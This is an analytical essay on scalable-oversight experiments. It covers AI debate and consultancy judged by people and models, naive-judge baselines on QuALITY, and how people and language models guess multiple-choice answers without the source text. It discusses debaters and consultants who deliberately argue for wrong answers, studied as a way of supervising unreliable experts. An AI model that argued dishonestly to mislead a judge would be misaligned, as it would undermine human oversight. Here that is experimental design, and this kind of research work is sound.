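Changing the time limit is a better test, and Parrish and colleagues did this with a smaller group of pilot judges. They began with 60 seconds, raised the limit to 90 for half of the second round, and used 90 and 120 seconds in the third. In the main text, they report that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and that judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In Appendix F, however, they report that accuracy rose with longer limits, and that the increase was "most pronounced" when judges had the passage alone.

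Both accounts could be roughly right if accuracy rose a little between 60 and 90 seconds and then fell. But the appendix's version matters more for a guessing trial, because it suggests that the unaided score depends more on the time limit than the debate score does. A longer limit would then make debate look less useful even if the arguments stayed the same. The pilot can't show how large this effect is, because the longer limits came in later rounds, when most judges had more practice and the writers had received feedback.

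### Adding a second turn

Debaters normally get to answer each other, so Parrish and colleagues tried again in October 2022 with written counter-arguments. From the 32 judges in their pilot, they kept the 16 who did best after seeing the passage. In the main experiment, these judges had up to five minutes per judgment. They could always consult the passage and snippets, but they saw the arguments in only one condition. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining, once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments.

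With a weak incentive to abstain, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time without arguments, compared with 72.8% and 20.4% after reading the first arguments. The counter-arguments didn't help either. Accuracy after reading them was 72.2%, compared with 74.8% for the second judgment without arguments. When Parrish and colleagues made abstaining worthwhile unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the judges abstained far more often, but the arguments still had no significant effect. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

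This study had no passage-only condition because the April study had already found that snippets help. That was reasonable for testing arguments, but we don't know how well these judges would have done with only the passage. Excluding abstentions, they were right about 81% of the time with snippets and a weak incentive to abstain, compared with 73% in the earlier study. They had more time, could skip questions, and had been selected for high scores, any of which could explain the difference.

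In a survey after the pilot, several judges reported that they guessed by choosing the option with more detail, much like test-wise students who pick the longest answer. There was no unaided condition, so it's impossible to tell whether this helped.

Debate did better in later experiments, but these often compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a significant advantage for human debate over human consultancy. Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found debate more accurate on claims about COVID-19. These comparisons with consultancy don't show that judges do better with debate than they would with a few good quotations and no arguments.

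### Five minutes and four options

Bowman and colleagues tested help from an AI assistant instead of debate. Without the assistant, participants had five minutes for each four-option question and averaged 48.6%, almost exactly what the speed validation annotators scored in 45 seconds.

Part of the reason may be that the average excludes the participant who scored 89%. Including that person would raise it to about 57%. The speed validation annotators also earned a bonus for each correct answer, whereas Bowman and colleagues paid participants at least $20 an hour regardless of accuracy. With only 100 questions, the true average could easily be several points higher or lower.

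Participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 38%, so they were right more often than they expected. Some of this gap may come from good guesses that didn't feel like knowledge, but participants could equally have found a relevant sentence and been unsure what it meant.

When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose only to 50.0%. Suppose each participant had independently found the answers to 31% of the questions, known which ones they had found, and guessed blindly on the rest. At least one of the four would have found the answer to 77% of the questions, and the weighted vote should have been right even more often. So the participants must have found many of the same answers, or been unable to tell when they had found one. When participants had the assistant, the vote raised accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%.

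The order of the conditions probably made the assistant's benefit look smaller. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant before answering a different 100 alone, and they saw the correct answer after each one. Anything they learned about the questions or the writers' habits would therefore have raised the unassisted score. Bowman and colleagues doubted that this feedback taught anything reusable, and accuracy in the assisted condition barely rose between the first and second halves. Tiredness could have lowered the unassisted score, making the benefit look larger.

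The unassisted score is a good baseline for judging whether the assistant helped, since the 28-point gain is too large for these problems to explain, but it's less useful for judging how the assistant helped. Participants often asked it for quotations or searched the story for specific terms it had mentioned, so it partly served the same purpose as the snippets in the debate studies. To learn how much the conversation added beyond helping participants find relevant passages, Bowman and colleagues would have needed another group with the relevant quotations and no assistant.

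## Judges who see only the question and two answers

The judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues could all look at the text, so their scores don't show how well people guess without it. Khan and colleagues measured this in their debate experiment by including naive judges, who saw the question and the two answers but no text or arguments. Human judges scored 60% as naive judges and 88% with debate, while language models scored 48% and 76%.

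The questions should have been hard to guess. Khan and colleagues started from QuALITY's HARD subset, the questions that most timed annotators had answered wrong, and used only old science fiction stories that their judges were unlikely to have read. They kept a question only if every untimed annotator had answered it correctly and rated it answerable and unambiguous. They then cut the options to the correct answer and the best distractor, and removed questions that no longer made sense with two options, such as those with an "all of the above" answer.

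### How Khan and colleagues measured human guessing

The 60% comes from a separate experiment that began on 10 January 2024, three weeks after the main debate test started. It had 24 questions and 480 judgments, or 20 per question. The judges came from the same pool of 21 people. Khan and colleagues had picked them from 30 recruits because their answers agreed with other people's and they wrote good explanations. The judges earned $35 an hour.

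Judges gave each answer a probability in steps of 5%. They couldn't choose 50%, so even a judge with no idea had to rate one answer as more likely. Naive judges favoured answers in a particular position more than judges who had read arguments did. Khan and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, so this bias couldn't favour the correct one, but it suggests that naive judges often had little other basis for choosing.

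By January, these judges had made an average of about 158 judgments each on QuALITY questions in the earlier experiments, all with arguments to read. They had learned the correct answers only during training, on 24 easier questions about *Slate* articles. But reading quotations from both sides often gives a person a good idea of which answer is right, so the judges could have picked up what right answers in QuALITY tend to sound like. Newcomers might have scored below 60%.

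The 24 questions were also different from the 47 in the main test, because nobody could judge the same question twice. All the questions had passed the same filters, and in the experiments with GPT-4 models as debaters, accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92% across question sets. But sets with similar debate accuracy can still differ in how easy their answers are to guess.

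The 60% is imprecise because it comes from so few questions. If all 480 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. But 20 answers to one question are mostly evidence about that question. If the questions' true guessing rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 9 points, or a range of 51% to 69%. The 48% for models, which comes from the 47 test questions, is at least as uncertain, so the gap between people and models could be due to chance.

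### How much of the 88% was there without debate?

Human judges scored 88% with debate, which is 38 points above chance. Naive judges, who saw only the question and the two answers, scored 10 points above chance, so about a quarter (26%) of the apparent benefit of debate was present without any arguments. The share is larger for consultancy, in which judges scored 78%, at 10 of 28 points, or 36%.

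Because the baseline is uncertain, so is the number of the 38 points that would be there without debate. It would be only 1 if people could really guess 51% of such questions, and 19 if they could guess 69%.

For their model judges, Khan and colleagues also report how much of the gap between a naive judge and a judge with the text each method closes:

(accuracy with the method − naive accuracy)/(accuracy with the text − naive accuracy).

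For model judges, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the naive baseline and the score of judges who had the text. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the text, but they expected such judges to score at least 89%. If the true figure were 100%, debate would have closed 28 of 40 points, or 70% of the gap. Measuring from chance instead of the naive baseline would give 38 of 50 points, or 76%. Using chance inflates this percentage less than it inflates the raw gain, because it also widens the gap. The percentage depends more on the assumed score with the text. If that score were 89%, debate would have closed 97% of the gap with either baseline.

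### Why subtraction is only a rough correction

Taking 10 points off the debate score assumes that a judge without cues would have lost all 10. That would be too large a deduction if the debate would have settled the same questions anyway.

Suppose that a judge either works out the answer or picks blindly, and that no judge abandons a right answer because of a debate. A naive accuracy of 60% then means that judges work out 20% of the answers from cues. An accuracy of 88% with debate means that they work out 76% from cues and debate together. The table shows how accurate judges would be with debate if the experimenter removed the cues.

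| Do cues and debate settle the same questions? | Questions settled by debate alone | Accuracy with the cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56% | 78% |
| As often as chance predicts | 70% | 85% |
| Debate settles every question that cues settle | 76% | 88% |

Subtraction matches the first row. The other rows are probably closer to the truth, because 81% of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations, and a good quotation can show a judge the right answer whether or not the options also give it away.

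The simple model may also overestimate how accurate judges are after a debate. An answer that sounds right is probably easier to argue for. If an experimenter swapped in a more tempting distractor, the judge would lose a cue and the dishonest debater would have a stronger case, so accuracy could fall below 78%.

Cues may also have affected debate's 10-point lead over consultancy, since they may matter more in one than in the other. Subtracting the same baseline from both scores would miss this difference because it leaves the lead unchanged. A judge who hears only a dishonest consultant has no opponent to supply the missing evidence, and may rely on whether the answer sounds wrong. By the same reasoning as in the table, consultancy would score between 68% and 78% without cues, so debate's lead could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

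Khan and colleagues could have tested naive judges on the 47 debate questions to check whether debate also helped on those that naive judges answered at the chance rate. They already rotated the debate and consultancy formats among judges, so that different people saw the same question in different formats, and could have added a naive condition to the rotation.

### Why people beat chance on questions that timed readers had failed

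People with no text could get 60% on questions chosen because most people with 45 seconds of access got them wrong. This is partly because the timed readers had four options, while the judges had two. Suppose people slightly prefer the key and find the three distractors equally tempting. If they choose the key 33% of the time, they choose each distractor about 22% of the time. If two distractors are removed and people divide their choices in the same proportions, they will choose the key 33/(33 + 22), or 60%, of the time.

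Accuracy of 60% with two options can reflect the same weak preference for the right answer as 33% with four. If each timed reader had a 33% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would enter the HARD subset about 79% of the time. Converting 33% to 60% may be generous, because Khan and colleagues kept the distractor that readers had named the best, rather than one picked at random.

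The most likely reason judges prefer the key is that it seems more plausible. It may fit the question better or sound more like something that would happen in a story. The wording may also influence them, for example if the key is more detailed. The timed readers had these cues too, but searching in a hurry could have misled them.

Noise in the HARD label can explain why guessable questions got past the filter, though it can't make anyone guess above chance. The other filters may also have raised the guessing rate. Khan and colleagues removed questions that careful readers disagreed about, and some of these had doubtful answer keys, so a sensible guesser would often have been marked wrong on them.

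Sampling error could account for much of the 10 points if the 24 questions happened to be unusually easy to guess. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, because blind guessers would rarely average 60% over 480 judgments.

Results for individual questions could separate some of these explanations, which the overall average can't do. If everyone could see the answer to five of the 24 questions and guessed blindly on the other 19, the average would be about 60%. A slight preference for the key on all 24 would produce the same average. With 20 judgments per question, these two cases would look very different, since blind guessers would get 15 or more right on only about one question in 50. An experimenter could fix the first problem by dropping five questions, but fixing the second would mean reworking nearly all the distractors.

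The timed answers that Pang and colleagues released would help test whether the HARD label reflects how guessable a question is without the text. If naive judges did as well on questions that no timed reader had answered correctly as on questions that two had, the label would be a poor guide to guessability. Someone would still have to give naive judges all four options to measure the effect of showing only two.

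The judges' written explanations might show whether they relied on plausibility or on wording, at least where they knew what had swayed them.

### What other experiments measured before the arguments

Most other debate and consultancy experiments with human judges have no comparable baseline. The table includes the assistant experiment by Bowman and colleagues because it also used QuALITY.

| Experiment | What people did without help |
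|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate (2022) | Answered with 90 seconds of access to the text |
| Bowman and colleagues (2022) | Answered with five minutes of access to the text |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Gave a probability for each answer before each debate |
| Khan and colleagues | Chose between the answers with no text, in a separate experiment |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Gave an initial judgment before each session |
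| Carro and colleagues | Chose an answer and gave their confidence before the session |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports the experiment closest to that of Khan and colleagues. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues also used HARD science fiction questions with two answers and hid the text from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, first with people making the arguments and then with GPT-4. Judges' accuracy was 84% in human debates, 74% in human consultancies, 78% in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies. The study had no condition without arguments, so these scores can't be compared with how well the judges would have guessed from the question and answers alone.

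If naive judges would have scored 60% here too, 10 of the 34 points by which human debate beat chance did not come from the debate. But these judges may have been better at guessing. They learned the correct answer after every session, and Michael and colleagues explained to them how QuALITY's questions were created and told them to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. These instructions were sensible, because some of the marked answers are debatable, but they encouraged judges to think about the writer's habits as well as the evidence.

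Michael and colleagues found signs that judges used their intuition. In 29% of the wrong decisions in human debates, about seven out of 24, the dishonest debater had played to a judge's false intuition. They reviewed only wrong decisions, though, so they couldn't count how often intuition had led a judge to the right answer.

The newer experiments with human judges use claims about the real world, so there is no story to withhold. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues asked about scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half their judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic. Starting accuracy in such experiments depends partly on who takes part, so it can't be used to measure how much judges can infer from the wording of the answers.

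Other studies have used models as naive judges, including *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025). In the latter, the small model GPT-4o-mini judges answers to 100 school mathematics problems. A naive judge can solve some of these, so its score measures mathematical ability as well as guessing. The baseline judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sees the problem and a single proposed answer, so it can't get cues from comparing two options.

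A model's baseline accuracy can't be used in place of a person's. When Carro and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about their topics without giving it any prior belief, it chose correctly 85% of the time before the debate, while human judges on the same set of topics chose correctly 41% of the time. The model's accuracy fell to 79% after the debate, but someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that debate had worked.

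### What confidence before the arguments could add

If judges give a first answer before seeing the arguments, the experimenter has a baseline for the same people on the same questions, which Khan and colleagues lacked. The experimenter can then see whether the arguments led judges to correct wrong guesses or only confirmed right ones.

A stated probability is harder to interpret than a choice. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%, and in 97% it was between 35% and 65%. They took this as evidence that judges could almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge. But suppose a judge always gives one answer 55% and the other 45%, and favours the correct answer on 60% of questions. That judge would be right 60% of the time if forced to choose, yet gives the correct answer an average probability of only 51%.

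If the judges' probabilities were accurate, their first choices could have been right at most about 57% of the time. If the judges were underconfident, as Bowman and colleagues' participants were, their first choices could have been right more often. The judges also had little reason to think hard about their first probability, because their score depended on the last one.

Judges' confidence can change even when their accuracy does not. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session became more confident, by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 4 points more for judges with low initial confidence than for confident ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. A difference in this direction would be expected if the initial answers were guesses,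 since people should give up a guess more easily than a belief.

A group's first answers can be a misleading baseline if the group scores low by chance. This may have happened in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, where judges started at 41.3% accuracy. The reported percentages imply about 92 judges, and a group that size would score 41% or less about 6% of the time by guessing. If the judges were guessing, their second guesses would have averaged 50% without any debate, which would account for nearly 9 of the 16 points they gained. If they held false beliefs instead, we would not expect their accuracy to rise on its own. A control group that answered twice with nothing to read in between would show how much accuracy changes without a debate.

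## How human guessers differ from machine detectors

Testing questions on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often test them on a language model instead. If the model picks the correct answer more often than chance without seeing the text the question is about, something other than the text must be helping it. It is harder to tell whether the same thing would help a person, and that depends partly on how researchers set up the model.

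One kind of detector is a classifier that learns from the dataset. Researchers take thousands of questions with known answers, delete the passages, and train the model to give the correct answer a high probability. They then test it on new questions. A model trained without the passages is called a question-only model, and one trained without the questions as well is called an options-only model.

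The other kind is a general language model that was not trained specifically on the dataset. Researchers leave out the text or the question and ask the model to choose an answer. It has to rely on what it learned from its training data, which may include the test itself.

A person also brings general knowledge, but sees far fewer labelled examples than a classifier does. Suppose the longest of four options is correct 27% of the time instead of 25%. A classifier could learn this from RACE's roughly 88,000 training questions. The average QuALITY annotator answered about 850 questions, which is too few to distinguish the pattern from luck, even with a careful count.

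Some of what a classifier learns carries over to other tests. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a model trained on RACE++ without the passages scored 59.1% on new questions from that dataset. It scored 46.1% on DREAM, a set of three-option questions about dialogues, where chance is 33.3%. Both datasets come from exams in English as a foreign language, though, so their question writers may share some habits.

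### Question-only models on QuALITY

Pang and colleagues trained five models to answer QuALITY questions without the text. The best, DeBERTaV3-large, was trained on RACE and then on QuALITY's 2,523 training questions. It scored 43.3% on the 2,128 test questions, and 55.4% when it also had excerpts from the text. These 2021 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they are still useful because Pang and colleagues reported them separately for the HARD subset.

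The question-only model scored 38.2% on the 1,044 HARD questions and must have scored about 48% on the other 1,084. The 10-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Pang and colleagues had used hurried people to pick out the HARD questions, which also removed some questions that a model could guess without the text.

Keeping only the HARD questions discards 51% of the test set and 57% of the questions the model got right, which is not many more than a random cut of the same size would remove. If we subtract the right answers expected from blind guessing, the second figure rises to about 65%. The model's chance-corrected score falls from 0.24 on the full test to 0.18 on the HARD questions, so it keeps most of its advantage over chance.

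The simplest explanation for the gap is that a plausible key or a silly distractor helps both the model and the hurried reader. The type of text may also contribute a little, because non-fiction makes up about 39% of the EASY questions and 21% of the HARD ones. If the model were 10 points better on non-fiction, the different mix of texts would account for about 2 points of the 10-point gap.

The model probably didn't gain much from recognising individual writers, because Pang and colleagues minimised the overlap in writers between the training and test questions. It could still have learned habits shared by the writers, who all worked under the same instructions and for the same bonus.

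### Does this conflict with the RACE result?

On RACE, people guessed correctly no more often on the questions that RoBERTa got right than on the rest, and the result on OneStopQA was similar. On QuALITY, the questions that people found easy were also easier for the model. These findings may not conflict, because they come from different measures and the QuALITY relationship is weak enough that the RACE measure could have missed it.

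We can estimate how often a timed annotator and the question-only model would both answer a QuALITY question correctly. Suppose annotators averaged 30% on the HARD questions and 70% on the EASY ones, and that within each group their success was unrelated to the model's. Both would then be right on 22.8% of questions, compared with 21.8% if annotators' success were unrelated to the model's across the whole test.

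A 10-point gap between EASY and HARD therefore adds only about one point of overlap. The true excess could be somewhat larger, because people and the model may also tend to succeed on the same questions within each group. But sampling error on the RACE overlap is about two points, so a relationship as weak as QuALITY's could easily have gone unnoticed there.

The experiments also differ in ways that could produce a real difference. The QuALITY annotators could search the text, while the RACE guessers had no text. The gap between EASY and HARD also varied by model. It was about 10 points for DeBERTaV3-large and 6.5 for RoBERTa-large, but only about 1 for the smaller RoBERTa-base. A different model might have shown more overlap with people on RACE.

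Even on QuALITY, though, the link is too weak for a model's right answers to show which individual questions people will find easy.

### Reasoning models that see only the options

Newer language models can write out reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three tests and told them to use any strategy necessary. The tests were ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, mostly at college level) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions).

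All the models scored well above chance without the questions. GPT-5, one of the leading models at the time, got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning didn't help much when the questions were missing. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the questions, but in 15 when they saw just the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score only slightly.

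The reasoning itself gives some idea of what the models were doing. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 written traces from three models on ARC and found five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are false as statements
- noticing what some of the options have in common
- inferring the missing question and answering it
- using a shallow cue, such as which number looks "messiest"

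When a model tried to infer the question, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU. Balepur and colleagues conclude that a high options-only score doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed, since models often found the right answer using knowledge and reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

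This depends on how far the traces reflect what really produced the answers. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. When they altered the options of 42 questions, the models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks make it less likely that the traces are irrelevant, but a model could still choose an answer for one reason and write down another. The 83% figure is also ambiguous, because a model that had seen the question in training might recognise the answer first and then reconstruct the matching question. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though none of the inferred questions matched the original word for word.

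One trace led Balepur and colleagues to a clear flaw in a question about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't see the question, chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle. People could probably use the same cue, but nobody tested them.

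These results don't transfer easily to reading tests. Inferring the question helps a model on ARC because it already knows the science. A judge in a QuALITY experiment is given the question, but knowing it doesn't reveal what happened in an obscure story. The shallow cues are more relevant to reading tests, but an overall options-only score doesn't show how much they contributed.

### Questions that models guess and people don't

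The largest gap between people and models comes from a test about a fictional gland, the Glianorex, which Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues invented for *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025). They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write textbooks about the gland, then 488 four-option questions in English, which they also translated into French. The models they tested had never seen the textbooks, so this was a no-source trial in which nobody could have answered from memory of the source.

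The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians answered 100 of the English questions and each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from chance. They said the questions relied on invented terms and that they had mostly guessed.

With 200 human answers, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the physicians could have been slightly better than chance, perhaps by as much as people were on OneStopQA, where they scored 31.9%. But the physicians scored far below the models. They also rated the questions 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7 for quality, so whatever let the models guess the answers wasn't obvious to experts looking for faults.

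Griot and colleagues tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, to look for the cue. It scored 70.1% with the questions and 46.5% with the options alone. The answers it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others. Its written reasoning sometimes favored the most specific answer or treated the Glianorex's diseases as if they resembled real ones. The reasoning also included made-up facts about the organ, which usually led to wrong answers.

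Another possible explanation is that language models wrote both the correct answers and the distractors. The details one model invents about a gland may be the ones another model is most likely to choose, even if a physician sees no reason to prefer them. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write them, which shows that the result isn't specific to one model. Testing this explanation would require people to write questions about the same organ, to see whether the models' lead shrinks.

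A simpler detector chooses the answer without a language model. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether correct answers are just more common in written text. For each question, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the combined options, assigned each passage to the option it most resembled, and chose the option with the most passages.

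When people wrote the distractors, this rule scored 34.0% on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, which is 9 points above chance. On three sets of university exam questions, it beat chance by only 0.9 to 5.9 points. The results varied much more when language models wrote the distractors. On SciQ, the rule scored 39.0% against distractors from the largest Qwen model tested, but only 19.4% against those from GPT-OSS-120B. A guesser who learned to prefer common terms from the Qwen model's distractors would therefore do worse than chance against GPT-OSS-120B's.

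Zotos and colleagues also showed the options, without the questions, to 106 people and asked which term the most people would recognise. For most question sets, people didn't favour the correct answer, and in some they tended to pick terms that were less common in Wikipedia. Zotos and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what everyone knows. Books, for example, mention green bananas more often than yellow ones.

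Nobody asked these people to find the correct answer, so this was not a guessing trial. But it shows that a term's frequency in Wikipedia is a poor measure of how familiar it seems to people, so someone who picks the most familiar option wouldn't be using the same cue. Exam results for the university questions are consistent with this, since students did no better when the correct answer was the more common term. However, those students had taken the course, so many wouldn't have needed to guess.

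People may also be bad at recognizing machine-written text. Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025), in *LLMs in the Classroom*, gave 25 computing students questions written by their instructor and by ChatGPT, and asked how likely it was that a human had written each one. The average estimates were 61.5% for the instructor's questions and 59.8% for ChatGPT's. However, the instructor had screened ChatGPT's questions first, and each question was written entirely by one or the other. Spotting a human-written answer among machine-written distractors in the same question might be much easier.

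The students scored almost 9 points lower on ChatGPT's questions than on the instructor's, so there was no sign that ChatGPT's were easier to guess. The comparison is imperfect because the average for the instructor's questions apparently includes eight that had no ChatGPT counterpart.

### Measuring how much a question depends on its text

An accuracy figure describes a whole test, but a detector's probabilities can also describe single questions. The effective number of options used by Liusie and colleagues comes from the entropy H of the model's probabilities:

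N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If the model gives one option 70% and the other three 10% each, H is about 1.36 and N is about 2.6. The measure describes certainty rather than accuracy, so it is useful only if the model is usually right when it is confident. After Liusie and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to correct for overconfidence, their model got 99% right on the 100 questions it was most certain about.

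They also estimated how much information the model gets from the passage, by subtracting its entropy with the passage from its entropy without it. On the 50 questions where this difference was largest, reading the passage raised people's accuracy by about 70 points. On the 50 where it was smallest, people still gained about 25 points, while the model gained only about 3.

So a low difference doesn't reliably identify questions that people can answer without reading. It can mean the model was already certain before seeing the passage, or that it was still uncertain afterward. The difference can also be negative, and the question-only model did badly on such questions. Liusie and colleagues attribute this to passages that contradict general knowledge, which are the ones a person most needs to read. The effective number of options is a better way to find guessable questions.

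Säuberli and Clematide use a measure called text informativity, which works for both people and models. It is accuracy with the text minus accuracy without it. They counted each option as a separate true-or-false judgment, so chance was 50%. The table gives text informativity for German test items by three writers.

| Who wrote the items | Measured with people | Measured with GPT-4 | Measured with Llama 2 |
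|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.294 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.227 | 0.253 |
| Llama 2 | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

People and GPT-4 rank the writers in the same order, although the differences between the top two are within the margin of error. Llama 2 ranks GPT-4's items first. All three evaluators found the items written by people the hardest to guess.

GPT-4's individual guesses also agreed with people's (an average kappa of 0.185) about as well as people's agreed with each other (0.136). This might mean that a model with no training on a dataset guesses more like a person than a trained classifier does, since it relies on general knowledge instead of patterns specific to the dataset. But the averages for individual participants ranged from 0 to 0.40, and Llama 2 scored only 0.051, so the evidence is weak.

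Raina and colleagues varied how much of the text a model could see, which is roughly a machine version of a timed trial. On several reading tests, accuracy rose steadily as the model saw more. But on 200 recorded speeches for or against a policy, the model was 64.5% accurate with the first fifth of the transcript and 65.0% accurate with all of it. Unlike the model, people in a timed trial can choose where to look.

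The speeches also show how to prevent guessers from doing better than chance. Each topic had equal numbers of speeches on both sides, and the question was always which side the speaker took. The same question and options therefore appeared equally often with each answer, so even a skilled or trained guesser could beat chance only by luck. The question-only model scored exactly 50%.

### What each result can establish

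If a detector beats chance, either the question or options contain usable information, or the model has seen the test before. People may not use that information, or even be able to. The physicians, for example, didn't pick up on whatever the models used in the Glianorex questions.

A detector that scores at chance doesn't prove that the questions give nothing away. When Pang and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa only on QuALITY, without the texts, it scored 26.4%, which is close to chance. When they trained it on RACE first, it scored 40.4%. The questions therefore contained clues that the model hadn't learned to use from QuALITY alone.

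Human results have limits similar to those of machine detectors. If people beat chance, they can guess some of the answers, whatever a detector finds. But if they score at chance, the result applies only to those people, with the practice and motivation they had. For example, a trial in which two physicians see 100 questions once and never learn the answers can't show what a judge would notice after a month of judging.

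### A matched comparison

None of these experiments compares people and machines on equal terms. The Glianorex trial comes close, since both had the questions and options but no textbook, but it had only two people and doesn't report which questions they got right. A better experiment would give both the same questions, withhold the same information, and show the model all the options together, as people see them. The instructions should match too, because when Balepur and colleagues replaced their instruction to use any strategy with a standard prompt, Gemini and GPT-5 sometimes declined to answer and scored slightly lower.

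The experimenter should then report agreement question by question, comparing the share of people who choose the key with the probability the model gives it. With only 20 people per question, some disagreement is inevitable. If true guessing rates varied around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, even a detector whose probabilities matched every true rate would correlate at only about 0.68 with the observed shares. Splitting the people into two groups of ten and comparing the groups would show how much agreement to expect.

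One group of people should also train on several hundred questions, seeing the correct answer after each. They would then guess on new questions, half by the same writers and half by different ones. If their scores rose only on the questions by the same writers, they would have learned those writers' habits. A control group that practised without seeing the answers would show how much of the gain came from feedback.

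A classifier should train on the same few hundred questions as the people. Models normally get far more labelled examples than people do, and without that advantage they might well do worse. Even with all of QuALITY's training questions, RoBERTa-large barely beat chance until it had also trained on RACE. If people learned more than the classifier from the same examples, a detector trained on a small dataset could miss cues that experienced judges would notice.
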